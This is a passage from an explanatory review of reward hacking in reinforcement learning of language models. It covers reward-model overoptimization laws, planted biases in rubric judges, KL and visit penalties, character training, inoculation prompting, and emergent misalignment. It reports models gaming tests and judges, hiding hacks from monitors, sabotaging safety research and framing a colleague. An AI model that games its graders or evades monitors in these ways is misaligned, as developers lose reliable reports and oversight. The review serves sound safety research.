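Repeated training problems could also explain the flat curves. Each step uses 16 problems, so 800 steps go through the set of 992 about 13 times. The honest runs may have learned to solve nearly all of these problems. Most groups would then have had equal rewards, and the runs would have stayed honest because learning had stalled. Researchers could test this by reversing the restart test proposed earlier, mixing exploits into an honest run at a normal learning rate and checking whether it returns to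 honest solving.

In another experiment, Wong and colleagues raised the average reward without making the problems easier. They gave partial credit for each test passed instead of requiring a solution to pass every test. The first 50 exploits in a run then received smaller advantages on average, as expected from the group baseline. Exploits took longer to spread after they first appeared, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking hardly changed. Partial credit reduces the advantage of a single exploit, but it doesn't produce more of the fully correct solutions that could replace it.

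### Why putting easy problems first can backfire

Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first can hasten hacking, but they changed only the order of the training problems. Wong and colleagues changed which problems were in the training set, so their results don't conflict with that finding.

Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If the problems come in random order, about 20% of honest attempts succeed throughout training, and exploits have to reach about 17% of rollouts to outnumber correct solutions. If the easy problems come first, the solve rate in the second half of training is 5%, and exploits have to reach only 4.8% of rollouts. Training on the easy half may raise the solve rate on the hard half, but if the gain is too small, correct solutions will be rarest when the policy is most likely to have found the exploit.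 Mixing easy problems into every stage of training would avoid this.

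## Learned reward models and judges: rising, levelling and falling quality

A unit test either passes or fails a program, so a coding policy can switch from solving problems to exploiting flaws in the tests. A learned reward model scores responses on a continuous scale and makes errors of many sizes. Training against it often improves the responses at first and then gradually makes them worse.

### The scaling laws of 2022

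For conversation, the true reward is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked both its scores and the gold model's.

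They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the initial policy:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

The KL divergence here is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

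best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β have different values for the two methods, but in both, α describes the initial benefit of optimization and β describes how quickly that benefit erodes. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for a reinforcement learning run. These constants are invented for illustration.

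| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | −2.41 |

The curve is almost flat around the peak, so a developer who stops somewhat late loses little quality. Further out, the curve falls with slope −0.2 · log(d/7.4), which steepens without limit. The policy returns to its starting quality at a distance of about 20, which is e times the distance of the peak.

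Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly depended on proxy size. In the example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.

Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but this result differs from the simulations of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks often did worse on the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that peak quality rose with the size of both the policy and the judge, but it covered only 16 configurations and did not estimate the variation between seeds.

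### Decline without sampling from the policy

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward, which lets it fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with reference summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with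 IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

These methods learn from a fixed set of pairs, not from responses the policy generates during training, so an exploit cannot earn more reward as it becomes more common. Quality can therefore decline without the self-reinforcement behind many of the coding results. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an underconstrained training problem. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in each pair change relative to each other, so it does not determine what happens to responses outside the data.

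### A ceiling on achievable quality

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law of a different kind in September 2026. They asked how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from its starting point. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The gain is then at most

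σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

or roughly the square root of min(log M, K). Each term in the minimum has its own proof:

1. For any positive number t, moving K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best one, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log n).

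Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more divergence cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%.

The proof that a policy can get close to this ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies only on those comparisons, the average proxy reward then equals the average true reward. When the comparisons provide no more information, the true reward would level off, but this would not be reward hacking, because the proxy reward would level off too.

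Training for too long wastes computation if quality levels off, but the run still ends with the best policy the data can support. If quality declines, the run ends with a worse policy than it had earlier, so the developer has to know when to stop.

The experiments do not show that gold reward levels off under a fixed proxy. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. These peaks grew with the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M reached 0.990 there, and the two forms were clearly distinguishable only for the larger proxies. The peaks do not show what happens to gold reward after them, and Aouad and colleagues say that pushing the proxy reward too far eventually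 lowers the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues' law therefore describes how the gold reward changes with harder optimization against one proxy, whereas Aouad and colleagues' law describes the best result available from a given amount of data. The 2026 experiments also involved no policy training. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats, but distances under best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable. Unlike the ideal proxy in the proof, a trained network can give badly wrong scores to responses that differ from its training data.

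An imperfect proxy does not necessarily cause quality to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every response's true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring response never lowers quality. The paper also lists other patterns from theoretical work on methods like best-of-n, including immediate decline and decline followed by improvement.

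### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of a reward model's rarest errors can matter more than its typical accuracy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay arbitrarily close to the starting policy, though their true quality is no higher.

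Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous error in its favour. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. The policy now gives responses with errors above t in a share 10/t of cases. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15 whatever the value of t, but the required divergence shrinks as t grows:

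| Error threshold t | Share above t before | Share above t after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses come from the same distribution as before, so average quality hardly changes. A limit on KL divergence would not rule this policy out.

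When errors have light tails, raising proxy reward far through error alone requires a large KL divergence. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 from errors alone requires at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats, by the same inequality that Aouad and colleagues use. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. For normal distributions, each gain in proxy reward splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of each gain is a gain in true quality, so the error slows improvement but doesn't reverse it.

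The researchers examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. A search for adversarial inputs found one that scored about 1.9 points above average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

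Even where such errors exist, training may not find them. In the second row of the table, the starting policy produces the relevant responses once in a billion attempts, so a run with 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would almost certainly never sample one. The theorem shows only that a KL limit permits these policies.

If reward models have light tails, independent errors cannot explain why quality fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality depend on each other, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. One of their examples is a proxy that is correct on average at every level of quality but is noisy only for middling responses. The highest scores then all belong to middling responses, and strong optimization brings quality back to average.

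The dependence between error and quality also explains why light tails offer no protection in coding. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 has no tail, but its error is still largest where quality is lowest, since a correct program has a quality of 1 and an error of 0, and an accepted exploit has a quality of 0 and an error of 1.

### Planting biases in a rubric judge

In rubric-based training, a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria. Such judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a testbed in which they plant one known bias at a time. One judge grades the response normally, and a second checks for a particular feature. The training reward is

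proxy = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The four features are certain words (such as "empower"), a friendly closing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

Six of the eight runs hacked. Onset here means the step at which the two rewards have clearly separated and the feature is common among top-scoring responses. The odds ratio is above 1 if successful responses in the first 60 steps were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature, and below 1 if they were less likely. The last column shows scores on a related benchmark. The starting model scored 31.7 on it for instructions and 42.8 for medicine, and models trained with the clean score reached 33.3 and 47.4.

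| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | – | None | – |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
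| HealthBench | Format | – | None | – |

Within each dataset, features that accompanied good responses caused hacking earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes these features more common. Similarly, triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio in both datasets and coincided with the lowest benchmark score. With only six hacking runs, this pattern needs further testing.

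The outcomes also differ in severity. All three hacked models on VerInstruct ended below the starting model. On HealthBench, two of the three ended slightly above it, but those two still lost most of the improvement that clean training would have brought.

The size of the bonus mainly affected when hacking began. On HealthBench, hacking with the planted words began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. On VerInstruct, the prevalence of the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. This format may have been hard for the model to produce, since it succeeded only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

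In the two runs without hacking, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close. Wang and colleagues think the model did not discover the bonus in time because friendly closings are too rare in instruction-following and rigid formats too rare in medical answers, but they did not train longer to check. The judge would have added 0.5 for the feature even to a perfect answer, so the policy with the highest reward uses the feature unless doing so lowers the clean score by more than 0.5. These runs had therefore probably not converged to a policy that avoids hacking.

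Hacking also occurs when nobody plants a bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges. Better training judges reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. A judge could apply the rubric correctly and still miss important failures that the rubric omitted. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

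### Retraining the reward model

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model, a procedure known as iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The 2022 law gives a prediction for this. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

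R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak moves from a distance of e^(α/β − 1) to k times that distance after k rounds of retraining. With the invented constants above, four rounds move it from 7.4 to about 30 and raise the gain at the peak from 1.5 to 5.9. Retraining would postpone the peak and raise the best achievable quality, but quality would still decline afterwards. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

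Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The best procedure trained each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in every round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

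Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse, although the formula describes this procedure. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues explain that long optimization had left the policy's responses with too little variety. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies helped on average, but the runs that had deteriorated most did not recover.

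Each round lasted a fixed 6,000 steps, even if quality had already peaked. The formula gives its best result when every round stops at its own peak, so the experiment leaves open whether continued training must fail. It does show that replacing the grader may not be enough to repair a policy. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, switching to complete tests soon removed most of the hacking, so that policy could evidently still produce honest solutions for the new grader to reward.

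Retraining the reward model may also come too late. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that escapes a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, too quickly for rounds of new labels to keep up. The paper's remedy is to refit the reward model continually on the generator's current samples.

### Whether a gradual decline is absorbing

Under the 2022 law, quality keeps falling without limit as the policy moves further from its starting point. A real run cannot follow the law forever, because among responses of limited length at least one has the highest proxy score, and a policy that always gives that response is a finite distance from the start. For the adversarial input found by Kwa and colleagues, the divergence would be about 1,340 nats. The experiments on declining quality do not show runs settling at such a point, so they are better evidence of the direction of training than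 of its endpoint.

Gao and colleagues found that distance from the initial policy increased throughout reinforcement learning, so a run passes the peak in quality and keeps going. If the proxy keeps scoring worse responses higher, nothing in the training reward brings the policy back. Past the peak, the policy therefore behaves as if it were approaching an attracting endpoint, but the data do not show the sharp boundary that "absorbing" would suggest.

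Runs with learned reward models and judges also show less sign of branching between hacking and honest solving than the LeetCode runs, where both earn the same reward. A reward model that gives its highest scores to bad responses is closer to the case where the exploit earns more reward than honest solving.

Average quality can change smoothly even when individual habits change abruptly. In CHERRL, the share of HealthBench responses with the planted wording rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on simulated conversations with patients and learned several such habits, including asking many questions at once and offering the patient a choice of answers. If several habits each become common quickly but at different times, average quality may fall gradually. Each habit could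 then be a separate attracting endpoint. Researchers could test this by tracking each habit individually and checking whether it later disappears under the same reward model.

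## Interventions that leave the grader unchanged

A developer who cannot repair the grader can still change the starting policy, the training prompts, or the objective. If the exploit earns more reward than honest solving, changing the starting policy should only affect how long training takes to reach the exploit, while adding a term to the objective can change where training ends up. If the exploit and honest solving earn the same reward, the starting policy can also determine where training ends up, as it does in the three-outcome model.

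### How large a KL penalty has to be

The KL penalty adds such a term. In the second variant of the three-outcome model, honest attempts start out ten times as common as the exploit, and the exploit earns 0.65 more on average. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives the odds of an exploit to an honest attempt as

0.1 · e^(0.65/β)

The run therefore ends in a mixture that depends on β. The same penalty also affects honest learning. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate the policy could reach under that penalty on a separate problem that has no exploit and that the reference policy solves 1% of the time.

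| β | Odds of exploit to honest attempt | Exploit share | Best success rate on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 16% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 27% | 6.9% |
| 0.28 | 1.0 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 66.5 | 98.5% | 99.6% |

A penalty strong enough to keep exploits in the minority also leaves the policy failing most of its attempts at the hard problem. This is because the penalty depends only on how much a response's probability has changed, and the probability of a rare correct solution has to increase a lot.

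GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. In groups of eight, this widens the gap of 0.65 to between about 1.2 and 1.7, so the odds are even at a β of about 0.55 instead of 0.28. Many runs use a far smaller β. With DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 and a gap of 0.65, the odds in favour of the exploit would be a 282-digit number.

Some runs also replace the reference policy during training, so the penalty only delays exploits instead of changing where training ends. Each time a run with β = 1 reaches its optimum and adopts that policy as its new reference, the next round multiplies the odds of an exploit by the same factor. The odds rise from 0.19 to 0.37, 0.70 and 1.35, so exploits are in the majority by the fourth round.

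With a fixed reference, the KL penalty should also let a policy that already hacks recover. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective has a single maximum on each prompt. At β = 1, a policy that always hacks would therefore return to a 16% exploit rate. The penalty can change the policy even when all eight rollouts earn the same reward, which makes GRPO's advantages zero.

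Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested several penalties on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models solved programming-contest problems in an environment with three known loopholes, which the prompt described along with an instruction not to use them. With β at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four models learned to hack at most settings. In a wider sweep with one model, smaller penalties led to faster hacking. These results match the arithmetic, since even 0.02 is far too small to outweigh a typical gap in reward. The training code also skipped groups with equal rewards, so the penalty would have no effect on a policy that hacks every time.

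In several long runs, the reward later collapsed to near zero, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. Hacking was not strictly absorbing in these runs, because the policy left it. But the policy did not switch to honest solving, and its return to hacking is what one would expect if hacking were an attracting endpoint.

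A stronger penalty may also make hacking harder to monitor. In two runs that differed only in β, the model with the larger penalty more often reasoned toward an honest solution and then hacked anyway.

### Penalizing where a policy goes

In tasks with many steps, a policy can stay close to the reference at each step and still reach a very different outcome. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of taking an irreversible wrong turn, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats per step, but the chance of taking the wrong turn within 100 steps rises from 10% to 87%.

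Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in the states and actions a policy visits. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the visits of a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. If μ and μ_base are the visit distributions of the new and base policies, the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of μ/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's visits. They prove that

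true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is below about 2.8, the true reward must have improved.

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy produces outputs that the base policy almost never produces. This matters for the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, where a limit on KL divergence would not rule out a hacking policy. In the earlier example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, and the one with 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

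Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, a chat model with a learned reward model, and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
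|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse seen without one, but with the KL penalty on actions, results in the pandemic and glucose tasks barely differed from the base policy's. In this version of the glucose task, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits measures that change directly. For the chat model, a single response is both the action and the visit, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters.

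The pandemic result also shows that staying close to the base policy can forgo most of the possible improvement. Training on the true reward raised it by almost 10 points, while the best penalty in the table recovered about 1 point.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that choosing the penalty strength by true reward, as in these results, is impossible in practice. They instead consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain, the worst-case true gain is

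r · g − √((1 − r²) · (χ² − g²))

This becomes positive at the same χ² as the earlier bound, so it certifies improvement in the same cases. But it measures the worst case exactly, so it ranks policies differently.

In the traffic task, the worst-case reward improved from about −19,600 standard deviations with the earlier method to −268. Most of the gain came from the new objective. When Liu and colleagues kept the old objective and only trained the network that estimates χ² more thoroughly, the worst-case reward was still −13,500. The true reward was slightly lower than with the earlier method in traffic (−750 against −666) and slightly higher in glucose (−48,200 against −49,700). The robust method is therefore more useful for protecting against a proxy that turns out to be bad than for getting more true reward from a known one.

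The protection also depends on the assumed correlation. In the tomato gridworld, where the base policy earned about 6, the method earned between 6.7 and 8.2 when the assumed correlation was between 0.2 and 0.6. It earned about 1 or less when the assumed correlation was 0.1, or 0.7 and above, so a developer who guesses wrong could do much worse than by keeping the base policy.

Like the KL penalty, a χ² penalty on visits changes which policy is best and should prevent complete absorption. The experiments compare policies at the end of training and do not test whether a policy that already hacks would recover.

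### Changing what the policy starts with

Khalifa and colleagues compared several interventions in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite the test. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to hack after fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% hacks. One intervention removed those hacks before fine-tuning. Another deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each successful hack. The others added text to the prompt.

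| Intervention | What the developer must know | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the fine-tuning data | Whether each example is correct, once | Near zero | About 0.78 |
| Deduct reward for hacks | Whether each rollout tampered with a file | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | What the loophole is | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | What the loophole is | Below 20% | Zero |
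| Prompt that describes the loophole, removed after training | What the loophole is | Near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Falls early, then partly recovers |

A policy that solves nothing and passes no tests also has a low hack rate, so the low rate under the strict prohibition doesn't count as a success. The deductions worked better the larger they were, and their effect carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15%. Every hack in this game requires editing a file, so comparing files before and after is enough to detect one, but most exploits are harder to recognize.

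Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering when a developer can check the data once, because it gave the highest true reward. But filtering changes only the starting policy. At a true reward of 0.78, an honest attempt would still earn less on average than the exploit, so a policy that sampled the exploit often enough should eventually adopt it. The runs lasted at most 625 steps (five passes over up to 4,000 problems in batches of 32). In Llama3.2-3B, a smaller share of hacks only delayed hacking. Removing all of them may have produced a longer delay or a different endpoint, but these runs don't show which.

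Developers can also try to give the model a disposition against hacking through character training, which teaches it to follow a written set of values, often called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They fine-tuned it on documents describing the rules and on answers that followed them, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that scored how well the model followed the constitution. Finally, they trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking.

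The character-trained models still learned to hack on programming tasks whose unit tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing. On one version of the tasks, the hack rate rose from 3% to 38% without character training and rose similarly with it. The researchers then made constitution questions, including questions about not gaming a metric, about a quarter of each training step. This did not reduce hacking either. The questions were single conversations, and what the model learned from them did not carry over to multi-step coding.

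This result is expected if character training changes the model's starting point but leaves the reward for hacking in place. A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues clearly shows such a delay. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on other prompts, the character-trained models' rate of harmful answers was 65% at step 120.

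Some effects of character training remained. On simple text tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model. On one set of coding tasks, however, language-model monitors caught fewer of their hacks. The study covers a single model. Every coding environment in it was hackable, so a weaker incentive to hack might have left more of the character intact.

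### Asking for the exploit during training

Prohibiting exploits in the prompt makes them rarer at the start, but the grader still rewards them. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack under all six, earliest when asked to and latest when told not to. This agrees with earlier results from Hu and colleagues, whose strictest prompt warned that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

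In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and removes the request when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced it for supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that passed the given test only by hard-coding its answer. When they requested such solutions in the training prompts, the model hard-coded less after training than a model trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

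The idea is that the request already elicits the hack, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the request. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the behaviour outside the normal range of prompts. Two findings support this explanation. Unrelated instructions in the training prompts worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts is not enough. In most cases, requests that drew out more of the behaviour before training also protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tests. The wording can matter a lot, though. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one request much less effective.

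In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. If the prompt requests the exploit while the policy samples its rollouts, exploits are common from the start and hacking begins sooner. Recontextualization avoids this by sampling a response to one prompt, such as the ordinary task, and then training on it as if it were a response to another prompt that permits the exploit. Wichers and colleagues outline this procedure for future work.

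Recontextualization samples responses with one prompt and trains the model on them with another. This should weaken the feedback that makes exploits more frequent. Rewarding an exploit makes it more likely under the training prompt, but the model samples it more often only if the change carries over to the sampling prompt. The same is true of correct solutions, so the method helps only if honest skills carry over more than exploits do. The update is also no longer the gradient of expected reward on either prompt, so the convergence results for policy gradient do not apply.

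### Hacking in training and misbehaviour elsewhere

Inoculation prompting gained attention because of an Anthropic experiment reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models that learned to exploit vulnerable coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become misaligned more broadly. Evaluating a run therefore requires measuring both whether the policy hacks under the training prompt and how it behaves under other prompts. Inoculation aims to change only the behavior under other prompts.

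Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions could not score as well as exploits. The models that learned to hack reached a hack rate of about 100%, with or without inoculation. The inoculated models scored about as low on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. In one of these tests, the model could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role.

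Putting the same message into earlier training did not work. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable, and it then defended that view even in debates. However, it began hacking earlier than models not trained on the documents, and was more misaligned after learning to hack. The prompt and the documents carried a similar message but had opposite effects, so a model's stated opinion of hacking poorly predicts what it will learn from hacking.

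Each run lasted only 24 steps with four problems per step. In the runs with documents, misalignment stayed flat once nearly every rollout hacked and GRPO's updates stopped. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a single switch to hacking. If the runs used a mixture of tasks and some rollouts kept failing, the policy would keep updating, and the behaviour might spread further.

Golechha et al. got less consistent results when they reproduced the Anthropic experiment. Their models learned to hack, but most showed little misalignment. One model, however, framed a colleague in 65% of trials. When they compared six prompts, inoculation did not help, and misalignment on two tests was highest with the prompts that encouraged hacking. They did only one training run per prompt, so chance could explain some of the differences.

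*The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers a possible reason why results differ. Across 120 fine-tuned models, it finds that a behaviour learned under one prompt spreads more widely when that prompt keeps the model's internal activations close to their default state. The correlation between distance from the default and how strongly the behaviour was confined to that prompt was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another.

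Earlier training can weaken this separation. Reward hacking learned under a playful prompt was normally 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to the playful prompt as it did by default, the difference disappeared. An inoculation prompt that works on one model may therefore fail on another with a different training history.

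The same paper adds a KL penalty that keeps a chosen reference character fixed during reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and preserved the gain in accuracy. This tradeoff between hacking and accuracy is much better than calculations for an ordinary KL penalty would predict, probably because the new penalty targets behaviour that the whole model shares.

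### Which interventions changed the endpoint

The evidence so far supports the following classification, which includes prompt orders and easier problems because they also leave the grader alone.

| Result | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Delayed hacking or had no lasting effect on it | Prompt orders found with SimHack, prohibitions in the prompt, small KL penalties, character training |
| Changed the endpoint | Easier problems (in four of ten seeds, up to 800 steps); inoculation prompting, for behaviour without the prompt (in two of three settings) |
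| Not tested long enough | Filtered fine-tuning data, large KL penalties, penalties on visited states, the penalty on the reference character |

The two entries in the middle row concern different outcomes. Easier problems kept some policies from hacking under the training grader. Inoculated policies hacked almost every time under that grader and stopped only when the developer removed the inoculation prompt. If the developer continued training under the same flawed grader with ordinary prompts, the exploit would earn reward again, and these experiments don't show that the policy would avoid it.

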